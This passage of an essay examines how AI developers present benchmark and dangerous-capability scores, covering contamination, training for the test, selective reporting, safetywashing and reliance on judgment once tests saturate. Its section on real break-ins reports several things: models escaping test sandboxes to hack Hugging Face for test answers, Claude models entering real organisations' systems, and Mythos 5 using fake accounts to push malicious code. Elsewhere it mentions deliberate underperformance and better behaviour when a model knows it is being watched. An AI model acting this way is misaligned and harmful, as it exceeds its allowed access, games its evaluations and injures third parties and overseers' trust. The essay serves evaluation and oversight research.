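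The remaining explanation is legal and reputational exposure, which is the hardest to check because companies rarely discuss it. A company that boasts about exploit-writing can say that defenders need it. It would be much harder to defend an advertisement saying that a model knows more than virologists about handling viruses, especially in court after an attack. Companies do still mention the risk. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 product page justifies its safeguards by warning that people could misuse such a model to "build dangerous bioweapons", but it omits any number that could be read as a boast.

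Customer demand and the chance of alarming the public together best explain which risk tests appear in launch posts and which stay in system cards. Companies tend to promote a risk test when ordinary customers can see a high score as a benefit to themselves. Exploit-writing tests qualify because defenders need that skill, and tests of programming and long tasks also qualify. Virology troubleshooting has legitimate uses, but the public would probably see the threat first.

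### Danger as advertising

Some critics think the warnings are a form of marketing. Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and linguist Emily Bender argue this in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026). They list a series of announcements, starting with Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI then disclosed that it had been responsible for a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta followed with similar disclosures, which Gebru and Bender describe as proud in Anthropic's case and reluctant in Meta's.

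Gebru and Bender argue that the companies describe their software in human terms to make it seem like an early form of general intelligence, and that journalists repeat the language. They write that when experts looked into the hacking incidents, the real problem was poor security. Calling a model "runaway" shifts the blame from the company to its product.

The essay's point about blame is strong, because a company chooses how to isolate a model during a test, and a headline about an escaped model makes that choice easy to forget. Its suggestion that the cyber claims are mostly hype has held up less well. Ten weeks after the essay appeared, the UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, backed the Critical rating with its Zero Energy results.

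A true claim can still be an advertisement. The cyber scores for Mythos on Fable's product page support Gebru and Bender's reading, as does Google's decision to promote Carbon's cyber skill while few people could use it. System cards can also read like advertising. In the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that they had "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released", which is important for assessing risk but could also be used unchanged to sell the models.

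Developers leave virology scores out of their launch posts, even though the scores are alarming, easy to explain, and presented with a comparison to human experts. This suggests that danger helps to sell a model mainly when it comes with a use that customers will pay for.

Gebru and Bender object to how companies present such results. The usual reply to the critics is that hiding the results would be worse for defenders, for governments, which would have to rely on private assurances, and for outsiders, who couldn't check a company's reasoning. That is a good reply to anyone who wants the results kept secret, but it doesn't address how they are presented. In biology, OpenAI published its thresholds, the human baselines and several ways of counting refusals without a slogan, and it could have treated ExploitBench the same way.

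Far fewer people read a system card than a launch post. A public-health official who read only the post would not learn that Astra outscores most virologists on their own problems. People who read the system cards can ask better questions. Mowshowitz, for example, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but pointed out that the company had not made clear what result would have changed its mind.

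## What rising scores show about hill-climbing

When a new model beats its predecessor on a test, the rise can come from five sources, which a launch table does not separate. The model may have better general ability. The developer may also have trained it on similar tasks, trained it on the test's own questions and answers, improved the scaffold, or run the test many times and reported the best result.

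Most readers of a launch post will assume that a higher score means the model has better general ability. Training on similar tasks, tuning the scaffold and choosing among runs all count as hill-climbing when the developer uses the test score as a guide. Training on the test itself can happen by accident.

### Telling the five sources apart

| Source of the rise | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
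| Better general ability | Scores also rise on many unrelated tests, including unpublished ones |
| Training on similar tasks | The lead shrinks when other models get the same practice, or when the tester changes the format |
| Training on the test itself | The score falls on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, or the model can recite parts of the test |
| A better scaffold | The lead shrinks when every model runs in the same scaffold |
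| Choosing which runs to report | The score falls when someone repeats the test or the developer publishes every run |

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 80% on a benchmark, up from 60% for its previous model. An outside tester runs the new model in the old scaffold and gets 76%, then averages several runs and gets 74%. On newly written questions, the new model scores 70% and the old one still scores 60%. The tester then gives the old model the same practice exercises as the new one, and its score rises to 66%. Of the original 20-point gain, the scaffold accounts for 4 points, a lucky run for 2, leaked answers for 4, practice for 6 and better general ability for 4.

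Real cases are harder to interpret because the effects overlap. Outsiders also usually can't retrain a commercial model, so they can rarely measure the effect of practice.

### A fresh copy of a school-maths test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examines whether answers to GSM8K, a popular public set of school-maths problems, had leaked. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models and matched them to the original set by the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers.

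The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older models that could not have seen GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, but the leading models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems also tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. Even those models had real ability, though, as Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

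The leading models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data carefully, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models.

If they are right, the result gives little reassurance about harder tests. A model gains nothing from seeing the answer to a problem it can already solve, so leaked answers matter most on questions it would otherwise struggle to answer. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were full of such questions when they came out.

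Paraphrased test questions can also get past filters that look for matching text, according to earlier work reviewed in *BAITBENCH* (2026). *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that are not in their input. It also describes an earlier report that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled hidden grading rules that were not in a task's instructions.

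### Practice for the kind of test

Testing a model on new problems of the same kind cannot show whether it has practised for the test, because a model trained on half a million school-maths exercises will do well on both the old problems and the new ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) directly measured the effect of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Practice, which they do not regard as cheating, includes adding exam-style questions to the training data or choosing training data by how much it improves benchmark scores.

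They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, using this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to train it and *r* is the score from guessing. Models begin to beat guessing when log *C* passes *c*, and α is how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K.

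The researchers then trained every model on the same data for each test. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards θ was close to zero on both tests. The older models had improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, as if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave only some of the older models practice, those models gained a lead similar to the newer models' lead, and it vanished once all the models had practised. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the original format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so skill at multiple-choice questions is the likelier cause.

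Test-taking skill can affect scores a great deal. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites work showing that models can learn to choose the right option on some multiple-choice tests without reading the question.

Newer models also led on GPQA, but their lead disappeared after practice on multiple-choice questions from other tests. The organisers of a public leaderboard had chosen GPQA partly because its restricted files made contamination unlikely. Restricting access can keep a test's answers out of training data, but developers can still train models on its format.

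The GPQA finding applies mainly to weak models. Nearly all of the 56 models used fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations in training, and Epoch AI found that models below that level did little better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Skill with the test format can explain much of the difference between two models that are mostly guessing, but not a rise from 50% to 96%.

Practice also removed only part of the newer models' lead on two harder tests, cutting it by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest problems in a maths benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice material was too different from these tests. Better general ability could also explain some of the remaining lead.

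Developers who check their training data usually look for copies of a test, so similar exercises can pass. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The benchmarks included three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. A model could still train for weeks on command-line tasks that pass this check.

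### Private variants, chosen runs and scaffolds

Before launching Llama 4 in 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score.

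Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with those companies. To see how much luck could affect a score, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If a company submitted 27 identical copies and published only the best score, that score would therefore be about 20 points too high on average, an effect called regressional Goodhart.

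The paper's simulations are a poor guide to the size of the effect. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one partly means choosing a better model. That is a legitimate way to develop a product if the company releases that version, but the site did not guarantee that the company would.

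Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned models with different shares of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. A developer could have advertised the doubled win rate, although most users would have noticed no comparable improvement.

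Developers run most risk tests themselves, so they can be selective even without a leaderboard. They can decide how many attempts a model gets, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Astra five tries at each flaw in ExploitBench. They can also leave out a test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers omit some scores because a test is saturated and others for reasons of cost or positioning. Readers of a launch table usually can't tell why a score is missing.

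Scaffolds can raise scores too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task from each of three models. The models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average. When another model picked the attempt that looked best for each task, the score rose to 78.2%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 84.4%. The gain is useful to customers if they get the same setup, but it isn't evidence of progress in the underlying models.

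### How much of a coding score is memory?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that models could recite some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) approached the question by asking ten models to name the file that needed fixing. The models saw only the project's name and the issue, not the code.

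OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of the Verified tasks. According to the paper's chart, it scored 69% on other tasks from the original SWE-bench, 59% on mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 55% on issues from seven other popular projects. Some issues mention a file or contain code that reveals the answer. Without those issues, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the seven other projects.

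An experienced Django programmer could also guess many of the right files, so a high score does not prove that a model has seen the test. The drop in scores on newer issues from the same projects is stronger evidence, because general knowledge of a project should help with both old and new issues. But newer issues can involve files added after the model was trained, which may explain part of the drop.

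Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the lines of code just before each fix and asked them to continue. o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage verbatim in 11.7% of tasks, the lowest share, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%, the highest. Some of those passages may be short and easy to guess, and the researchers did not run this experiment on other projects for comparison.

In September 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues published *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, a stronger experiment that measured how much worse the models did when the projects were disguised. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing its behavior. For example, Django's QuerySet could become LedgerSuite. The program still had the same bug and tests.

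The disguise lowered scores on Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming had the largest effect. The models also needed more steps, mostly to find their way around the code. To check whether the disguise had made the tasks harder, the researchers applied it to issues written after the models' release. The models needed more steps there too, but their scores did not fall. Familiarity with the original projects is therefore the best explanation for the drop on Verified.

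The estimate of 6 to 14 points may be too low, because a model that remembers the logic of a fix can apply it under new names. The estimate also comes from models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are smaller than the models that lead developers' launch tables. But Claude's scores on Verified rose 73.5 points, from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Unless familiarity matters several times more for the strongest models, it doesn't explain most of that rise.

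### What benchmark scores have in common

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined scores for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation between models. A model's score on one test therefore helps predict its scores on others. It would predict little if scores rose mainly because developers trained for one test at a time.

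*Safetywashing* used a similar method to check whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They combined these into a single capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on the capabilities score.

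| Test | Correlation with the capabilities score |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (understanding long texts, used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's view) | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% |
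| WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the safety tests closely tracked general ability, so a developer could raise them by building a bigger model. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main US college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

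The correlations for WMDP are negative because the researchers scored every test so that higher meant safer, and a model that knows more about weapons is less safe. Without that reversal, knowledge that could help an attacker correlated with general ability about as closely as the two maths exams correlate with each other. Even a developer that never trained for WMDP would therefore expect its raw score to rise as its models became more capable.

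The researchers considered WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing because stronger models look worse on it. They did not consider the reverse, now common with cyber tests, where a developer presents a high score on a test of danger as proof of quality. This is easier because scores on such tests closely track general ability, so a high score is evidence of a better model.

These correlations are less informative about small differences between leading models. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of 2024, and almost any test will separate models that far apart. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a large, consistent gap between a leading system and a small one usually reflects a real difference in ability, but that a gain on one coding benchmark is poor evidence of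 general improvement when the developer has optimised for that benchmark.

A common factor does not rule out targeted training, because scores will also rise together if the richest developers train for every popular test at once. Researchers can learn more by removing the common factor and studying what is left. *AI Cartography* (2026) accounted for general ability in this way and found that larger models had almost no further advantage on GPQA. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the remaining gains came almost entirely from how developers had tuned their models.

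The remaining differences also reflect developers' priorities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second factor was nicknamed "Claudiness", meaning strong coding but weak vision and maths. Anthropic may have trained especially hard for coding benchmarks, or for the customers who pay to use its models for coding. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

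### Did publishing risk tests speed up the capabilities they measure?

Publishing the tests could have made models dangerous sooner only if developers trained on them or on tasks modelled on them, the resulting skill carries over to real attacks, and the developers would otherwise have gained that skill later.

The argument that publishing these tests sped up progress starts with a point from Thomas Kwa of METR, that any task a program can grade can become a reinforcement-learning environment. Kwa did not argue that publishing such tests speeds up progress, but the cyber suites fit his description well. CyberGym and ExploitGym together contain about 2,400 automatically graded tasks. A developer that uses them, or copies their design, has less work to do in finding suitable flaws, rebuilding old software and writing the checks. Rival companies can also compete on published scores, as OpenAI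 and Anthropic did on CyberGym in June 2026.

The strongest counterargument is that customers pay for models that can program, so developers would have trained heavily on code whether or not SWE-bench existed. The raw material for SWE-bench and CyberGym was also already public, so a developer with thousands of engineers could have built similar exercises itself.

The timing also makes it less likely that models learned their most worrying skill, writing exploits, from published benchmarks. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws. Academics published ExploitBench and ExploitGym the following month, so the model cannot have learned to write exploits from them. Cybench and CyberGym were available earlier, but they mostly don't test exploit writing. Publication could still have helped later models. The best ExploitBench score rose from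 18 of 41 flaws in May to all 41 in September, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that rise came from practice on similar tasks.

Scores have also risen on unpublished tests, such as Anthropic's internal coding tests and the UK AI Security Institute's private hacking exercises. This is good evidence that the improvement is more than memorised answers, but it doesn't show whether practice on published tests caused it. If such practice had made models better at hacking, their scores on unpublished tests would have risen too.

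In the Arena experiment, narrow practice doubled the score on one test but did little for other tasks, which gives some reason to think that such practice carries over poorly. Exploit-writing may be different, because a task built from a real browser flaw is much closer to a real attack than a popularity vote is to useful work. Publication therefore probably had its largest effect, if any, on the exploit tests, which are realistic and take specialist skill to build. The effect was probably negligible for GPQA, because it has only 448 questions and developers already had plenty of science questions to train on.

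Developers could settle part of this by disclosing what they train on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks in METR's suite, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models might have seen the flaws in ExploitBench. Both statements cover only the test material, not training tasks built to resemble a risk test. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on similar tasks can affect scores more than leaked questions do.

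## Whether a targeted risk test still warns

Practice on similar tasks can raise a model's score on a risk test even if the model has never seen the questions. Training for a test therefore tends to make scores too high, so the test flags more harmless models as dangerous. Scores are too low when elicitation is weak or when a model fails on purpose, which OpenAI admits it probably couldn't catch reliably in Astra. A false alarm wastes a developer's time and money. A score that is too low is worse, because the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

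### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, so an untested model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A test gives high scores to 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Then 180 dangerous models and 80 safe ones get high scores, so a model with a high score has a 69% chance of being dangerous.

Developers then start training for the test, and 60% of the safe models score high. The high scorers now include 480 safe models and 180 dangerous ones, so the chance that a high-scoring model is dangerous falls to 27%. Low scores lose much less reliability. The share of low-scoring models that are dangerous rises from about 3% (20 of 740) to about 6% (20 of 340). But fewer than half as many models now get the reassurance of a low score.

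| Situation | Dangerous models that score high | Safe models that score high | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains for the test | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Developers train for the test | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Testers elicit poorly | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Every model passes | 100% | 100% | 20% | no low scores |

A test is informative only if dangerous models are more likely than safe ones to score high. When every model scores high, 20% of the high scorers are dangerous, the same share people expected before the test.

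Whether these changes matter depends on the decision. Suppose the harm would be ten times as bad as the burden of the precautions that prevent it. The precautions are then worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. The developer should take them if there is no test, and also after a high score, whether that score puts the chance at 69% or 27%. Only a low score can justify skipping them. It still does when false alarms are common, because the chance of danger after a low score is then 6%. With poor elicitation, the test misses half the dangerous models and the chance after a low score is 12%, so the developer should take the precautions whatever the score.

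### Three views of a high score

The example assumes that training for a test leaves harmless models harmless, but the training might make them better at the dangerous activity itself. Suppose it turned 500 of the 800 safe models into dangerous ones, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. The test would again produce 660 high scores, but 630 (95%) of those models would be dangerous. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether a high-scoring model had a 95% or a 27% chance of being dangerous.

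Developers mostly treat high cybersecurity scores as real warnings because they think the scores reflect actual skill. OpenAI counted the ExploitBench results among its reasons for rating Astra Critical, even though it suspected the model had already seen some of the flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range results later supported the rating.

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view of coding tests. It thinks they can lose their meaning once models have seen the answers or the remaining tasks are faulty, and it gave up on two versions of SWE-bench within about five months.

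In 2023 Anthropic set the tests in its safety framework to trigger well before a model became dangerous, so a test that triggers has worked as intended even if the model turns out to be safe. People then have to judge the danger from other evidence, and Anthropic now publishes its judgment in Risk Reports.

### Real break-ins during cyber tests

Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to compare models' cyber scores with what the models did to real systems. In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal-only research model in an isolated environment with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal software, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended this and described it as a by-product of the models' attempts to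 solve the test.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that the test was ExploitGym and that the break-in at Hugging Face was meant to steal the answers. A score obtained that way would not have measured performance on the intended tasks. But breaking into a real company is much stronger evidence of dangerous skill than a high ExploitGym score.

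Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a real system in January. Anthropic had missed this case when it searched about 141,000 transcripts, because it did not know that some other tests also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The break-in went unreported for months even though Anthropic records its tests, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that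 a model is safe.

The January case also shows that a low score on a very hard test doesn't mean a model is harmless to weaker targets. In tests published that May, Opus 4.6 never reached the top step of ExploitBench and solved only 1.7% of ExploitGym. But it had scored 100% on the Cybench puzzles, and many real systems are easier to break into than a modern browser.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and deliberately given it internet access, which was the institute's normal practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the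 model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this explains the better behaviour of newer models.

These incidents support the view that high cyber scores reflect real skill, because nobody had built the targets as test exercises. But a few break-ins are poor evidence of how often models would succeed against well-defended companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two things that exploit tests don't measure: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A capability test can leave out that willingness because a human attacker would supply it, but a developer deciding whether to let a model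 work unsupervised has to consider it.

### Best performance and reliability

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about a fifth of its runs. That is a serious result for a risk assessment, even though customers would not buy a product that worked so rarely.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's best performance can differ from its reliability. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

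The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With several tries, they could find a right answer in every group. But when a group counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Occasional slips can produce a drop this large. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time.

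Kelly and colleagues started with only those questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. That selects for questions that models answer inconsistently, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary easy questions. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matters little for writing exploits.

The least consistent model in the main comparison scored 18.6% on the strict measure, although it could find a right answer in nearly every group. If the questions had tested a dangerous skill, the strict score would have made a capable model look almost harmless. An attacker can often discard failed attempts and use the one that works, so a risk test needs to measure a model's best performance. Giving Astra credit for each ExploitBench flaw if one of its five tries succeeded was therefore a sensible way to test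 for danger, but in a launch post the result makes the model look more reliable than it is.

Safeguards have to work every time, so reliability is the right measure for them. Astra's refusal rate is 91.5%, so someone who made ten forbidden cyber requests would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer if each refusal were independent.

Some capability thresholds also depend on reliability. A model that makes frequent mistakes can still speed up research if people or programs can check its work easily, but it can't replace the people who do the checking. OpenAI's agents, which succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, could greatly help a researcher but are far from fully automating the work.

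### Flawed coding tests in a safety case

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough to train or release. OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it acknowledged that flawed evaluations can mislead people about a model's capabilities, "misrepresenting safety cases".

This supports the view that targeted tests lose their meaning, but although memorised answers raise scores, most of the faults in the audit lower them. If those faults make about a quarter of the tasks impossible to pass fairly, a model that scores 60% has solved 80% of the rest. A safety case based on the uncorrected 60% would understate what the model could do, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

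Exploit tests are less likely than coding tests to reject correct work, because any code that retrieves an ExploitGym flag must have worked. The judge rejects attacks that use the wrong flaw, but researchers can count those separately. Developers have advertised both cyber and coding scores. The lower risk of rejecting correct work is a good reason to trust the cyber scores more.

### Judgment after a test saturates

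Once every new model passes a risk test, a developer can no longer use a low score to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic declared the cybersecurity test Cybench saturated in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In another system card, it wrote that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. In cybersecurity, Anthropic had evidence from flaws that Mythos Preview had found in real software, and it restricted the model's release. For AI research, it relied much more on its staff's judgment.

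In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR noted that the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of staff who used the model.

METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed to its own research on how poorly people answer such surveys, including a 2025 trial in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

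METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. This evidence reasonably supports the conclusion, but developers can't use post-release evidence to decide whether to release a model.

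METR's time-horizon result for Opus 4.6 was also imprecise. Cotra wrote that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in that range. But even the top of METR's interval, 66 hours, is much shorter than a research programme that takes people months. A test can be too imprecise to rank models and still good enough to rule out a particular danger. Ruling out dangers this way became harder as models improved, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

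METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By August, this speed-up had become the main issue. In its public Risk Report that month, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

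METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether the models had crossed the threshold depended on how Anthropic chose to describe an uncertain estimate. METR's suggested wording would have let readers see how close the company was to the threshold.

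### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

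METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

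Hill-climbing on benchmarks has some effect on any index built from them. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If rivals train harder for these benchmarks, their high scores could make the tests look easier than they are, which would make Anthropic's progress look slower.

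The evidence also comes mostly from one kind of work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that many of the tasks have clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier research. In METR's new tests that November, models were much weaker at open-ended tasks.

Public scores would have given a weaker warning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A launch table contains only models that a company chooses to announce, so people who follow headline metrics will tend to notice an acceleration late.

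METR based its conclusions mostly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose which findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Judgment can draw on far more information than a benchmark, but readers who can't see that information can't tell whether they would have judged it differently.

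METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of them then moved their forecasts for superhuman AI researchers to 2027, a bigger change than most benchmark results cause, although the best evidence in METR's report is secret.

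### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs. A company can therefore meet the threshold before any model reaches a particular score.

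In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

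Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 is below two but does not contradict this, because it covers only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI. Anthropic's definition requires overall progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause.

Cotra tried to work out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. A model's capability depends on computing power and on better methods. She estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra settles on about ten times.

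Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, surprisingly close to her estimate. This supports her estimate only modestly, because her calculation depends on several rough assumptions and METR has found that people judge their own speed-up badly. But it does show that the staff's figure could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, even though it sounds far too high.

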